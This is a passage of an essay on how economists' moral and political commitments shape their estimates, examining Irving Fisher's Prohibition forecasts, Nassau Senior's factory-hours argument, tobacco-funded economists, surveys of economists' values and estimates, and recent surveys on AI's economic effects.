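Nobody can check an adviser's forecast until a law has been in force for some time, and by then few people remember what the adviser hoped for. Some past advisers left a record of both their hopes and their forecasts. The fullest is that of Irving Fisher, a Yale professor and the most-cited economist of the 1920s on money and business cycles. Fisher was the chief defender among economists of Prohibition, the US constitutional ban on making and selling alcoholic drink from 1920 to 1933. He put a money value on the policy and defended that value in three books.

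### How Fisher came to oppose alcohol

Fisher fell ill with tuberculosis in 1898. He took three years' leave from Yale and spent another three on a reduced workload, according to *Nudging to Prohibition?* (Curott and Snow 2023), a reassessment of his work on alcohol. While recovering, he studied how to get well and stay well, and concluded that alcohol was a poison. He then turned to economics and decided that drinking also made the nation poorer. He had lost his father and two older siblings, and *Prohibition and the Economists*, a Mises Daily excerpt from a book by the economist Mark Thornton, reports that he supported anything that might lengthen people's lives.

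In 1907 Irving Fisher thought it unwise for the state to regulate personal indulgence, and suggested only some restraint on the liquor trade, such as expensive licences. By 1912 he favoured a complete ban. That year he told students at Oberlin College that the normal use of beer and whiskey was "none at all", and assured a Senate subcommittee that he had reached his view through a "thoroughly disinterested study". In 1916 he founded the Committee of Sixty to lobby Congress for national prohibition, and became its president.

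Fisher's moral commitment was that health and long life matter more than almost anything else. Separately, he held a prior belief that even moderate drinking does serious damage. He denied that he was trading liberty for health, arguing that a drinker in the grip of a habit was not free and that Prohibition therefore enlarged personal liberty.

### Six billion dollars a year

Fisher published his first estimate on a handbill in May 1917. He reasoned that 200,000 workers were unfit for work each day because of the previous night's drinking, and that many more were working slowly because they were drunk. He concluded that prohibition would add at least $2 billion a year to a national income of $40 billion, a gain of 5%. The absent workers can account for only about $200 million of that, because the United States had about 40 million workers, who each contributed an average of about $1,000 a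 year to national income. The other $1.8 billion had to come from workers who turned up but worked slowly, and nobody had measured how much slower they were.

By 1919 Irving Fisher was citing a study that, he said, showed that two to four glasses of beer reduced typesetters' output by 8%. He applied this figure to the entire American workforce and announced that Prohibition would add between $7.5 billion and $15 billion a year to the economy, according to a passage from Daniel Okrent's history *Last Call* reproduced on the economics website Econlib (2014). Prices had risen since 1917, but not enough to explain an estimate four to seven times as large as the one he gave that year.

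In *Prohibition at Its Worst* (1926), Fisher now put the gain at $6 billion a year or more, the figure that became famous. Thornton's book shows how he calculated it.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency lost per drink | 2% | Experiments on one to five people at a time |
| Drinks per worker per day | 5 | Assumption |
| Efficiency lost per worker | 10% | 2% × 5 |
| National gain from sober workers | At least 5% of income, about $3.3 billion | Half of the 10% loss |
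| National gain from closing the drink trade | About another 5% | Workers and materials move to other industries |

The people in these experiments took strong doses on an empty stomach just before starting work, and in some cases the only subject was the experimenter. Most working men drank beer with meals, hours before their next shift. Multiplying by five also assumes that the fifth drink does as much harm as the first, whether a worker takes them in an hour or over an evening. Fisher had no better evidence for his inputs than for a hypothetical loss of 1% of the next day's efficiency per drink with supper and an average of two drinks per worker. Those inputs would give a gain of about $660 million by the same method, a fifth of his figure.

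Clarence Darrow, the famous American defence lawyer, and the writer Victor Yarros attacked Fisher's calculation in a book-length reply, *The Prohibition Mania* (1927). They openly called themselves "100 per cent opponents" of Prohibition and convinced individualists, and denied having any financial stake in the liquor trade. They showed that Fisher had taken the 8% loss among typesetters and divided it by two and by four to get a loss of 2% to 4% per glass. They called it childish to conclude from this that a daily glass would have any such effect. The objection is sound, but they also claimed, without evidence, that a glass of beer probably raises productivity slightly.

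Fisher took most seriously the criticism of Herman Feldman, an economist whose articles had appeared in the *Christian Science Monitor*, a newspaper that championed Prohibition. Feldman called Fisher's $6 billion estimate "merely a guess" of the kind that propagandists issue, and remarked that a depressing thought could cost a worker 2% of his efficiency. In *Prohibition Still at Its Worst* (1928), Fisher conceded that he had applied the laboratory figures "too uncritically" and had neglected that alcohol's effects wear off during the day and are weaker after food. But he wrote that $6 billion still seemed a conservative minimum.

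Fisher had reasons for keeping the figure. One researcher thought that alcohol did more harm in daily life than in the laboratory, because people drink again before the last dose has worn off. Workers also did much of their drinking at weekends, and seven pints of whiskey in two days do more damage than a pint a day. Fisher added that employers had noticed an improvement under Prohibition, and argued that nobody would notice a change of less than 5% without measuring it. But employers who expected an improvement might have noticed one that was not there, or credited Prohibition with one that had other causes. In Feldman's survey of absence after weekends and paydays, fewer than half of the 287 replies reported considerable improvement, and a third of the employers who saw one did not attribute it to Prohibition. Fisher also argued that his critics had offered no lower figure, but they had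 said that the evidence could not support any figure.

### What the estimate left out

Fisher counted about $3 billion as the gain from closing the alcohol trade, because its workers and materials could make something else. He was right that brewery jobs are not a benefit in themselves. But people had been buying the beer, and economists normally assume that buyers value a product at least as much as they pay for it. On that assumption, moving $3 billion of production from beer to cars and milk yields no net gain, because drinkers lose at least as much as the buyers of cars and milk receive. Fisher's whole $3 billion gain therefore depends on giving drinkers' pleasure zero weight.

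Critics on different sides of politics saw that Fisher's case for prohibition counted the labour saved but left out the pleasure of drinking. Darrow and Yarros pointed out that the country could also save labour by abolishing chewing gum, silk stockings, baseball and golf. The economist David Henderson, writing on Econlib, adds that people are not productive when they play tennis, yet nobody concludes that the state should ban it. Fisher himself printed the objection in 1928, in a summary of his opponents' case. He answered that drink did bring enjoyment, but that it was "an unearned felicity", for which the drinker later paid with interest. He cited life insurance records in which moderate drinkers had a death rate 32% higher than abstainers. That would justify reducing the value given to the pleasure but not leaving it out, though abstainers may also have differed from drinkers in income,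 work and habits.

Curott and Snow offer a better defence of Fisher, arguing that he anticipated modern behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices depart from their own interests. Fisher thought that drinkers did not know the risks, could not weigh distant harms properly and lacked the willpower to act on their own judgment. If he was right, he had a reason to ignore what people pay for drink, because it is a poor guide to what drink is worth to them. Curott and Snow accept that his statistics were sometimes questionable, and they find an older kind of paternalism alongside his theory, including contempt for people "of low mentality". They also worry that modern behavioural economists could move from gentle nudges towards bans, as Fisher did.

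The theory is respectable and applies well to addicts, but it cannot justify the whole $3 billion because it applies poorly to someone who has a glass of wine on Sundays. Fisher answered that moderate drinkers often become heavy ones. To use that in a calculation, he would have needed to estimate how many did and count the pleasure of those who didn't.

The omitted costs varied widely in size. Thornton (1991), in a paper for the Cato Institute, reports that the federal Bureau of Prohibition's yearly budget rose from $4.4 million to $13.4 million during the 1920s, and that the Coast Guard spent an average of over $13 million a year enforcing the ban. Together, these were less than half of 1% of the gain that Fisher claimed, although states and cities also spent money. Correcting only the enforcement costs would not have changed Fisher's conclusion.

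Fisher's opponents also made mistakes that suited them. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, the main campaign for repeal, put the cost to the federal government at $936 million a year, mostly in lost liquor taxes. Fisher replied in his book on the 1929 crash, *The Stock Market Crash – and After*, that a tax only transfers money, so ending it makes the government poorer and the former taxpayers richer by the same amount. This is correct economics, but it leaves out the drinkers who now paid bootleggers instead of the Treasury, and the labour spent on smuggling and hiding liquor, which was a loss to the country.

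Fisher often said that no economist would oppose him on Prohibition. He organised a discussion of it at a meeting of the American Economic Association in St Louis and wrote to every economist he thought might speak against the ban, but found nobody willing. By his own account, some replied that they did not oppose Prohibition, and others that they would not care to take part if the discussion was limited to its economics. In the book on the crash he wrote that many economists opposed the ban on grounds of personal liberty, but none on economic grounds. If "economics" means output and excludes liberty and enjoyment, his limit on the discussion ruled out most of the case against him.

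### The forecast that the law would work

Estimating what a nation would gain from sobriety does not show whether a law would achieve it, and Fisher addressed that question separately. In January 1919, while states were still voting on the constitutional amendment, he published an article in the magazine *The Independent* to reassure readers who doubted that the government could enforce Prohibition. He argued that wartime restrictions on alcohol had worked fairly well and that the forces in favour of the ban were stronger than those against it, so Prohibition would succeed in the long run.

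The war was a bad guide to peacetime because millions of young men were in the army and the country was in a mood for sacrifice. Fisher's own side relied on this point nine years later. Opponents of Prohibition often compared the late 1920s with 1919 or 1920, when drunkenness was unusually low, so the law appeared to have made things worse. Fisher's 1928 book prints a letter from a Yale colleague, Henry Farnam, who objected that the war had made 1919 abnormal. Farnam was right about the comparison, but his objection also undermines the forecast.

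Fisher's view of addiction also conflicted with his confidence about enforcement. He believed that alcohol destroyed the drinker's will. Such a person will pay a high price and take risks to get a drink, which gives smugglers and illegal brewers a strong reason to supply it. Darrow and Yarros made this objection in 1927. The economist Gary Becker later based a theory of crime on how a profit-seeking firm decides whether to break a rule. The BBC column *What prohibition's failure means for the legalisation of cannabis* uses Becker's reasoning to explain why the ban failed. When a price rise does little to reduce demand, someone will meet that demand at the higher price.

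By 1926 Fisher was telling the Senate that the state of enforcement was intolerable, though not as bad as people said. Fiorello LaGuardia, a New York congressman, told the same hearings that nobody could judge Prohibition because "it has never been enforced in this country" (LaGuardia 1926, *Fiorello LaGuardia on Prohibition*). That July the official in charge of enforcement reported dismissing 875 agents, about a quarter of the force, for offences including bribery, extortion and drunkenness.

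Fisher concluded that the government should enforce Prohibition more strictly. Norway had given up a milder form of prohibition that permitted drinks of up to 21% alcohol, and he took this to show that half-measures fail. Marginal Revolution's *Irving Fisher on Prohibition* (2013) quotes him praising Kansas for tightening its law whenever opponents attacked it. He compared foreign systems of licensing and taxation as they worked in practice with an American ban as it would work if properly enforced. Evidence of failure could hardly change his mind, because he treated each failure as a reason for stricter enforcement. On the last page of his last book about Prohibition, in 1930, he conceded that it was absurd to expect officers to stop people brewing at home. After repeal in 1933, he blamed the failure on haste, saying that the ban had come before an education campaign could prepare the public.

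### What Prohibition did to drinking and work

Nobody kept honest records of the illegal alcohol trade, so both sides argued from indirect signs such as arrests for drunkenness. Arrest counts depend on what share of drunks the police choose to arrest. In 1926 Fisher adopted an estimate that police had arrested 40% of drunks before Prohibition and 90% a few years into it. In 1928, after sending a questionnaire to police chiefs, he changed the figures to 55% and 70%.

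To his credit, Fisher's revision cut his own estimate of the law's success by more than half. If a city arrested 100 people for drunkenness both before and after the ban, the 1926 figures imply that actual cases fell from 250 to 111, a drop of 56%. The 1928 figures imply a fall from 182 to 143, a drop of 21%. Fisher also said that no arrest figures were reliable and that he had discussed them at length mainly to show how his opponents misused them.

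The most thorough study of the period was Clark Warburton's *The Economic Results of Prohibition* (1932). The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment requested the study and paid for part of the early work. Warburton estimated drinking in three ways, from the sources of supply, from death rates and from arrests. He found that alcohol consumption per person had fallen by nearly a third between 1911–14 and 1927–30, while consumption of spirits had risen by 10%. The association could not have welcomed the first finding, which contradicted LaGuardia's claim that Americans were drinking just as much as before.

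Warburton's other findings weakened Fisher's case. He found that Americans were spending about as much on alcohol as they would have if the old conditions had continued, because drinks cost more and people had moved from beer to spirits. If so, there was no $3 billion of spending to shift to the motor and milk industries. He also found no measurable effect on productivity or industrial accidents.

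Warburton was most careful when he examined absences at a gunpowder factory in Delaware. Supporters of Prohibition said it had ended "blue Monday", when workers stayed at home with hangovers, and the federal Bureau of Prohibition published the factory's figures as proof. The Monday absence rate had fallen from 7.41% in 1907 to 2.35% in 1929. Warburton calculated how fast it had been falling in each period.

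| Period | Yearly fall in Monday absence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1907–13, before Prohibition | 0.21 |
| 1913–24, when Prohibition began | 0.23 |
| 1924–29, under Prohibition | 0.26 |

The rate hardly changed. The factory attributed the better attendance to improvements in its workforce, and Warburton pointed to shorter hours, lighter tasks and new ways to spend free time. The Bureau had used 1907 as its baseline, when it should have used the decline already under way.

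Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, re-examined the question with modern statistical methods. No direct figures exist for the price or quantity of drink in the 1920s, so he used indirect measures and tried a range of assumptions about people's tastes. He concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. To explain this, he suggests that demand may respond little to price, that a ban may make drink more attractive, or that evading the law cost so little that prices did not rise much. He found some support for the last explanation. Warburton estimated a fall of nearly a third, and the results differ mainly because the two men made different assumptions about what would have happened without the ban. Miron is a prominent advocate of legalising drugs, as is Thornton, who supplies many of the best-known criticisms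 of Fisher. Their commitments are as strong as Fisher's were, so their choice of assumptions deserves the same scrutiny.

### How far Fisher's convictions explain his errors

Fisher was clearly committed to Prohibition, and he admitted several errors in his analysis of it. The evidence linking his commitment to the errors is good but indirect. His biographer Robert Allen found no false data in the first book, but thought that "his own convictions carried him beyond the limits of strict scientific analysis". Ray Westerfield, a colleague at Yale, wrote that Fisher's eagerness to promote his causes distorted his judgment. Fisher's response to his critics is stronger evidence than either opinion. He accepted that his method was faulty, listed the faults, and still reported the same $6 billion, so the estimate probably rested on something other than the evidence he gave for it.

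A rival explanation is that Fisher was overconfident about everything. In October 1929, nine days before the stock market crashed, he declared that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau. He had no moral cause to serve in that case, and he had staked his own fortune, which he lost. Westerfield's example of distorted judgment was this episode, not Prohibition. In *The Stock Market Crash – and After*, Fisher lists the expected benefits of Prohibition among the reasons for high share prices. He also grants that Feldman had criticised his method "with some justice", but still maintains that the economic value of the ban is beyond question.

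Overconfidence can explain why Fisher made bold guesses and defended them. It explains less well why so many of his choices favoured the ban. In a small example from Okrent, Fisher credited Prohibition when arrests for foul language in New York fell by 20%. He did not consider that the public might have become more tolerant of swearing or, as Henderson suggests, that the police were busy chasing bootleggers. Most likely, his general overconfidence made his errors large and his convictions about alcohol made them favour the ban, but no document separates the two influences.

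Fisher tried to guard against his own bias. For the 1928 book he asked organisations on both sides for material, gave each side half of every chapter, and promised to hold back his own opinions until the end. He said he would print only facts and let them speak for themselves. Weber had warned that presenting facts this way is a very effective means of promoting one's own preference. Each chapter also put the opponents of Prohibition first and its supporters last.

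### Nassau Senior's last hour

In 1837 Nassau Senior, who had been Oxford's first professor of political economy, made a simpler error, which can be checked with basic arithmetic. Campaigners were pressing Parliament for a ten-hour day in the cotton mills, and Senior opposed them in his *Letters on the Factory Act*, addressed to the minister responsible for trade. The existing law allowed mills that employed people under 18 to run for twelve hours on weekdays and nine on Saturdays, an average of eleven and a half hours, or 23 half-hours, a day.

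Senior imagined a mill owner with £100,000 of capital, of which £80,000 was in buildings and machines and £20,000 in raw cotton and wages. The mill sold £115,000 of goods a year, so each of the 23 half-hours in the working day accounted for £5,000 of yearly sales.

| Half-hours of each day | Yearly value | Purpose, according to Senior |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £100,000 | Replacing the capital |
| 1 | £5,000 | Making good the wear on the mill and machines |
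| 2 | £10,000 | Net profit |

He argued that the entire net profit therefore came from the last hour, and that a law shortening the day by an hour would destroy it.

The £100,000 in the first row cannot be the yearly cost of replacing the owner's capital, as Senior said, because £80,000 of that capital is buildings and machines, which wear out slowly. He had also already allowed £5,000 for that wear in the second row. If the owner spent only £20,000 a year on cotton and wages, plus £5,000 for wear, the profit would be £90,000 a year on a capital of £100,000, which no cotton mill made. Senior's figures make sense only if the owner spends £100,000 a year on cotton, wages and fuel by using the £20,000 about five times.

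The owner's spending falls when the mill runs for fewer hours, because idle machines use no cotton. Cutting an hour from the day reduces sales by two twenty-thirds, from £115,000 to £105,000. If spending falls in the same proportion, by about £8,700, net profit falls from £10,000 to about £8,700, and the owner's return on capital falls from 10% to 8.7%.

A more pessimistic case assumes that the workers' weekly pay stays the same. If cotton and fuel made up £60,000 of the yearly spending, the owner would save only £5,200 and the profit would fall by almost half. That would be a serious loss and a reasonable argument against the bill, but the owner would still make a profit. Although Senior's calculation was wrong, he was right that a business with expensive machines loses more than others when it has to stop them early.

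In the same passage Senior calculated that a thirteen-hour day would need about £2,600 of extra working capital, so he knew that a mill needs more cotton when it runs longer. He did not apply this to the yearly cost of a mill running shorter hours, where it would have weakened his case.

Historians explain the mistake in different ways. Karl Marx mocked it in *Capital*, presenting Senior as a professor whom the manufacturers had summoned to Manchester to learn the economics he was supposed to teach. J. Bradford DeLong called the argument a "famous blunder" in the title of a 1986 article, treating it as a mistake to be explained rather than a deception. Gary Anderson, Robert Ekelund and Robert Tollison argued in 1989 that Senior is better understood as a consultant arguing the mill owners' case. John Pullen defended Senior's reasoning the same year, and DeLong replied to him.

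Senior's belief that the state should not fix the working hours of adults is well documented, and so are his sources. He toured the mills and printed with his letters the minutes of a conversation with a mill owner, Edmund Ashworth. He also printed a letter from Leonard Horner, one of the inspectors who enforced the factory law, which someone merely speaking for the mill owners would probably not have done. He confused the stock of working capital with a yearly cost, which suggests that he stopped checking once he had the answer he wanted, but people with no stake in a question also make this mistake. The link between the error and his beliefs is weaker than in Fisher's case because there is no later edition in which Senior faced the objection and kept the result. Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours in 1847, and the cotton industry went on growing.

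### The Tobacco Institute's economists

During the 1980s the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobbying organisation, built a network of economics professors across the United States to oppose cigarette taxes. Industry files that lawsuits later made public document the network. James Savarese, a consultant, helped to run it with Robert Tollison, one of the three economists who would soon describe Senior as a consultant. Its members testified to legislators and wrote opinion articles for their local newspapers. The Institute paid for the articles, and its staff and lawyers could comment on drafts, but newspaper readers usually saw only the professor's name and university.

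The professors argued that cigarette taxes fall hardest on the poor, and that smokers already pay enough tax to cover the costs they impose on other people. Both arguments had some support. Poorer smokers do spend a larger share of their income on cigarettes. In 1989 Willard Manning and colleagues, who were not working for the industry, estimated in a medical journal that American smokers probably did cover those costs at the tax rates of the time, partly because those who die early collect less in pensions. In their articles, the professors tended to write less about the main benefit of a higher tax, which is that some people smoke less or never start, and live longer.

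The payments could have an effect without changing anyone's mind. Many of the professors worked in a tradition already suspicious of taxes and of the politicians who levy them, but professors who held the same opinions and received no fee mostly did not write to their local newspapers about cigarette taxes. The Institute could choose economists whose views suited it, in the states and at the times that mattered. A legislator who read similar articles by professors in several states would have taken them for independent judgments. Even if each article was sincere and accurate, together they gave a false picture of what economists thought.

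The files therefore establish a firmer link than anything in Fisher's or Senior's papers, because they connect particular payments to particular articles, but they cannot show how much the fee influenced any one professor's opinion. Journals and some newspapers have since adopted rules on disclosing such payments. Warburton also took money from a campaign, but his book reported a fall in drinking, a finding the campaign had no reason to want. He published his tables and methods, so supporters of Prohibition could check them for errors, which readers could not do with a short newspaper article that gave no data.

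## What surveys and published estimates show about economists

Cases like Fisher's cannot show how often economists' values affect their advice. To find out, researchers have asked the same economists about both values and facts, and have compared economists' published estimates with their politics.

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) report the best-known survey of this kind in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*. In the summer of 1996 they wrote to specialists at 40 leading American universities. They received answers from 65 labour economists, who study wages and employment (a 39% response rate), and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending (66%).

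The respondents marked how strongly they favoured or opposed a list of policies, such as raising the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 an hour. They also gave their best estimates of quantities that should matter when judging those policies, such as the percentage of teenage jobs lost when the minimum wage rises by 10%. Another four questions were about values, two on how much the government should redistribute income, one on the right balance between equity and efficiency, and one on the balance between individual and social responsibility.

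The economists disagreed on policy in their own fields about as much as if they had marked the scale at random. At least three-quarters of respondents took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a 25-cent-a-gallon increase in the gasoline tax.

### Values against estimates

To investigate the disagreement, Fuchs and colleagues calculated correlations between the different kinds of answers. A correlation of 0 means two answers are unrelated, and 1 means one predicts the other perfectly. The table gives the median correlation for each pairing, ignoring plus and minus signs.

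| Pairing | Labour economists | Public economists |
|---|---|---|
| Values and policy positions | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Estimates and policy positions | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Estimates and the policies they should bear on | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Values and estimates | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Economists' policy positions followed their values much more closely than their estimates. Limiting the comparison to estimates that economic theory links to a policy made almost no difference.

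Labour economists' support for the minimum wage increase was tied more closely to their values than to their predictions, contrary to Friedman, who had used the minimum wage to argue that economists mostly disagree about predictions. Fuchs and colleagues combined the answers to the four values questions into one left–right score, which alone accounted for 51% of the variation in support. Estimates of teenage job losses alone accounted for 2.5%, and adding them did not improve on the score alone. An earlier survey by Robert Whaples had found that labour economists who expected larger losses were less supportive. Fuchs and colleagues note that Whaples did not allow for differences in values, but that cannot explain the conflicting results, because they found no significant link between expected job losses and support even when they left values out.

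Friedman's view fit the results on school funding better. Economists who thought test scores would rise if states, rather than local districts, paid for schools were more likely to favour the change, and once the analysis controlled for this belief, their values made no significant difference. Beliefs about facts also mattered for affirmative action. Labour economists who attributed more of the gender pay gap to employer discrimination were more opposed to ending the federal programme, even when their values were the same.

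The survey probably exaggerates the weight of values, because respondents did not always understand the factual questions in the same way. For example, the middle half of the public economists' estimates of the share of wealth held by the richest 1% of households ran from 20% to 50%. Some may have counted pensions as wealth while others did not. Random differences like these weaken the correlation between estimates and anything else.

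The values questions also measured more than moral commitments. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba accepted in an earlier draft, *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), that the answers could equally be called general policy preferences. On a scale where 50 means no change, labour economists put the government's proper role in redistribution at 56 on average. When asked to assume that redistribution would do no economic damage, they put it at 69, and the average among public economists rose from 53 to 71. The first answers must therefore have partly reflected beliefs about how much damage redistribution does.

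In the survey, the correlation between economists' values and their estimates was small, but 30% of the individual correlations among labour economists and 18% among public economists were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The survey cannot show whether economists' values influenced their estimates or the reverse.

### Confidence intervals that were too narrow

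For many of the quantities, respondents also gave a 95% confidence interval, a range they thought had a 95% chance of containing the true figure. Nobody knows the true figures, so Fuchs and colleagues checked the ranges against the average of all respondents' best estimates. If economists judged their own uncertainty well, only slightly more than 5% of the ranges should miss this average. On the typical question, 41% of labour economists' ranges and 34% of public economists' ranges missed it. About 21% in both groups missed even the value that the most ranges included.

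Differences in how respondents read the questions could make economists look more overconfident than they are. To test this, Fuchs and colleagues looked at four measures of how much men's work responds to pay, and found that the choice of measure could explain less than a fifth of the variation in respondents' estimates. It would have to explain about 80% to show that economists were not overconfident.

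The one clear exception was the effect of trade unions on their members' wages, where only 12% of the ranges missed the average. Fuchs and colleagues credit this to the economist H. Gregg Lewis, who spent many years working out why studies of that question disagreed. For most other questions, a government that takes its high and low estimates from a single adviser will probably get a range that is too narrow, whatever the adviser's politics.

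### Agreement on an expert panel

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They studied a panel of about 40 prominent economists, drawn equally from the top seven American departments. The University of Chicago's business school regularly sends the panel statements about current economic questions, and members publicly agree, disagree or say they are uncertain. Across 80 statements, only 6% of answers contradicted the majority view, and 32 statements drew no opposition.

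That standard of agreement is easy to meet because it does not count "uncertain" as dissent. When Gordon and Dahl counted every answer that differed from the most common one, the figure rose to 30%. They also looked for liberal and conservative camps. On statements likely to divide the panel, they marked which answer fitted a free-market view and which reflected worries about inequality or market failure. The responses were consistent with every member having the same probabilities of giving each answer, whereas camps would have led some members to give the free-market answer repeatedly.

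Panel members agreed most on statements that had been heavily researched. The share of uncertain answers was about 25 percentage points lower on statements with a large literature than on statements with none, and the share of dissenting answers was about 8 points lower. The most divisive statement was that cheap gas from fracking would significantly increase American exports. It has no obvious connection with left or right, but economists had hardly studied it.

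Both sets of findings can be true because the researchers asked about different things. A panel member can agree that a higher minimum wage would cost some teenagers their jobs without saying how many, or whether higher pay for the others is worth the lost jobs. Fuchs and colleagues asked for an exact number and a judgment of the policy. Their respondents' average estimates also matched the published research well, even though individual answers varied widely. Older surveys show the same difference. In a 1992 survey of 464 economists, respondents largely agreed on questions of fact but were deeply divided over what the government should do.

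The panel was also a small group of well-known people answering under their own names, which may encourage caution, while Fuchs and colleagues promised anonymity. Gordon and Dahl did not ask about values, so they could not have found a link between values and policy positions. Neither result is very reassuring about AI regulation, where economists have little past research to agree on.

### Reading politics from the text of articles

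Surveys depend on what economists choose to reveal. In *Political Language in Economics* (2024), Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu instead predicted economists' politics from their academic writing.

1. They matched members of the American Economic Association to records of campaign donations and to 35 petitions signed mainly by economists. Someone who gave more often to Democrats or signed more left-leaning petitions counted as left-leaning, and the reverse as right-leaning. Among the 238 economists who had done both, nobody's donations contradicted their petitions.
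2. They collected the text of about 80,000 journal articles and working papers. Of the economists who had written them, 2,471 had a known political leaning.
3. They looked for phrases that one side used more than the other. "Child care" and "minimum wage" leaned left, while "rent seeking" and "stock return" leaned right. Since many phrases change sides between subjects, they also made predictions subject by subject. "Transaction cost" leaned right in articles on labour discrimination and left in articles on macroeconomic policy.
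4. They trained a statistical model on four-fifths of these economists, and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested everyone.

Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist at random, the best version of the model ordered them correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model can therefore detect a pattern across the profession, but it is far too weak to identify any one adviser's politics. Jelveh and colleagues also had to assume that phrases indicate the same politics in economists who never make political donations or sign petitions as in those who do.

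They then applied the model to the Chicago panel. Members whose writing the model placed further to the right gave more free-market answers, as did members whose donations or petitions showed they leaned right. Gordon and Dahl had no separate measure of members' politics, and their search for distinct camps could have missed a mild tilt across the whole panel.

### From partisanship to published estimates

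Jelveh and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether economists' politics predicts their results. They gathered 237 published estimates from reviews of subjects such as job training, the minimum wage and the effect of unions on productivity. For each subject, they used the earlier survey to determine which results favour conservative policies, then compared the estimates with their authors' average predicted politics.

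Authors whom the model placed further right tended to report estimates that favoured conservative policies. Estimates by the most left-leaning and most right-leaning authors differed by about one standard deviation, roughly the usual distance between a study and the average for its subject. Politics still accounted for at most about 4% of the overall variation. Jelveh and colleagues found no such correlation for quantities with no clear political side, such as the value of a recreational area.

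They also reran the analysis in 324 specifications. Partisanship and estimates were correlated in the expected direction in 93% of them, and the correlation was also statistically significant in 29%. When they shuffled the economists' politics at random, fewer than one shuffle in a hundred produced results as strong. But when they used actual donations and petitions instead of the model's predictions, only a few dozen estimates remained and the correlation was no longer significant. The article later describes that correlation as significant, contradicting its own table.

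Jelveh and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with the top rate of income tax, using a formula from the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez:

τ = 1 / (1 + 1.5ε)

Here τ is the best top tax rate, and ε measures how strongly high earners respond to tax. If ε is 0.2, their taxable income rises by 0.2% when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. The rate should be lower when the response is stronger. The 1.5 describes how unequal the highest incomes are.

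| Authors' predicted politics | ε | Best top tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest left | 0.20 | 77% |
| Average for the subject | 0.31 | 68% |
| Furthest right | 0.44 | 60% |

The first and last rows are predictions for authors at each end of the political range, based on the general relationship between politics and estimates, not the findings of two particular studies. In a draft, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) gave a wider range, from 84% to 58%. The published range uses a slope of 0.367 between politics and ε, but the table of main results gives 0.279 for the same measure of politics, which would narrow the range to between 74% and 62%. The direction is the same in all three ranges, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

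Calling any of these rates the best also involves a moral commitment. The formula gives the rate that collects the most money from top earners, and it assigns no value to an extra dollar they keep. An economist who thought people have a strong claim to what they earn would choose a lower rate at every value of ε.

### What the correlation cannot show

An economist's findings may have shaped their politics. Someone who keeps finding that minimum wages destroy jobs has a reason to become more conservative. To limit this effect, Jelveh and colleagues predicted each author's politics from only the first half of their papers, and the correlation between politics and findings remained. Predicted politics also changed little between the first and second halves of a career. Late findings are therefore less likely to explain the correlation, but economists could still have formed their politics from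 early results or from what they learned as students.

Economists also choose their fields, and their politics differ by field. The model placed labour economists to the left of the average, and finance specialists, macroeconomists and business school professors to the right. Comparing estimates of the same quantity removes much of the effect of this sorting, but economists who study the same quantity still choose their methods, and a method may give higher estimates for sound technical reasons. Jelveh and colleagues could examine the choice of methods only in research on how pay affects the amount people work, and there were too few studies to settle the question.

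Even if politics influences estimates, party loyalty is not the same as a moral commitment. A Republican donor may think taxes are unjust, or may only believe that they discourage work, and the second belief could affect an estimate just as strongly. The correlation also doesn't show which side is wrong. Left-leaning authors may be underestimating ε, right-leaning authors may be overestimating it, or both may be true.

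Jelveh and colleagues tentatively favour the explanation that political preferences, conscious or not, lead economists towards particular findings. Experiments in which many teams analyse the same data can rule out some of the other explanations. Jelveh and colleagues suggest that summaries of research could give more weight to results that go against the average politics of a field. This would correct a shared bias, but it would also give weak studies more weight for being unusual.

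### Surveys of economists on AI

Recent surveys of economists mainly cover AI's effects on growth and jobs. In 2025 the Chicago panel considered whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that most members were uncertain how large the effects would be but agreed that AI would raise productivity.

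Karger and colleagues ran a much more detailed survey between October 2025 and February 2026, covering 69 economists along with AI specialists, people with a record of accurate forecasting and members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, then forecast the economy under each. On average, economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. That estimate may already be out of date.

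Asking the questions in this order separates beliefs about technology from beliefs about economics. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year around 2050, and 3.5% in the rapid scenario, where the typical economist's range ran from 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they held different prior beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they held different prior beliefs about how soon it would arrive.

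The survey also asked respondents how each of six policies would affect growth and employment, and separately whether they supported it. Among economists, 72% supported retraining workers, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. According to a critical post on the blog thinkingaides, economists preferred a "Manhattan Project" for AI to a basic income or a tax on computing power. None of these policies sets rules for testing AI systems or making them safe.

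Karger and colleagues measured factual beliefs and policy preferences separately, but they do not describe any questions about moral commitments. An economist may oppose a job guarantee because they expect it to reduce growth, or because they believe the state should not be the employer of last resort, and only the first reason would show up in a forecast. Nobody seems to have applied the 1996 survey's approach to AI safety rules yet. Researchers would have to ask the same economists whether they support a particular rule, what they think it would cost and prevent, and how much they would give up to prevent a death.

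## Experiments in which many analysts study the same data

Economists usually choose their own questions, data and methods, so a correlation between their politics and their published estimates has several possible explanations. A many-analyst study rules out some of these by giving separate teams the same data and question. Any differences in their results then come from how they analysed the data. If the organisers also recorded the teams' political views beforehand, they can check whether those views correlate with the results.

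Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke published such an experiment in 2022. They invited researchers to form teams of up to three and test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Everyone who finished the tasks became a co-author of the article, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

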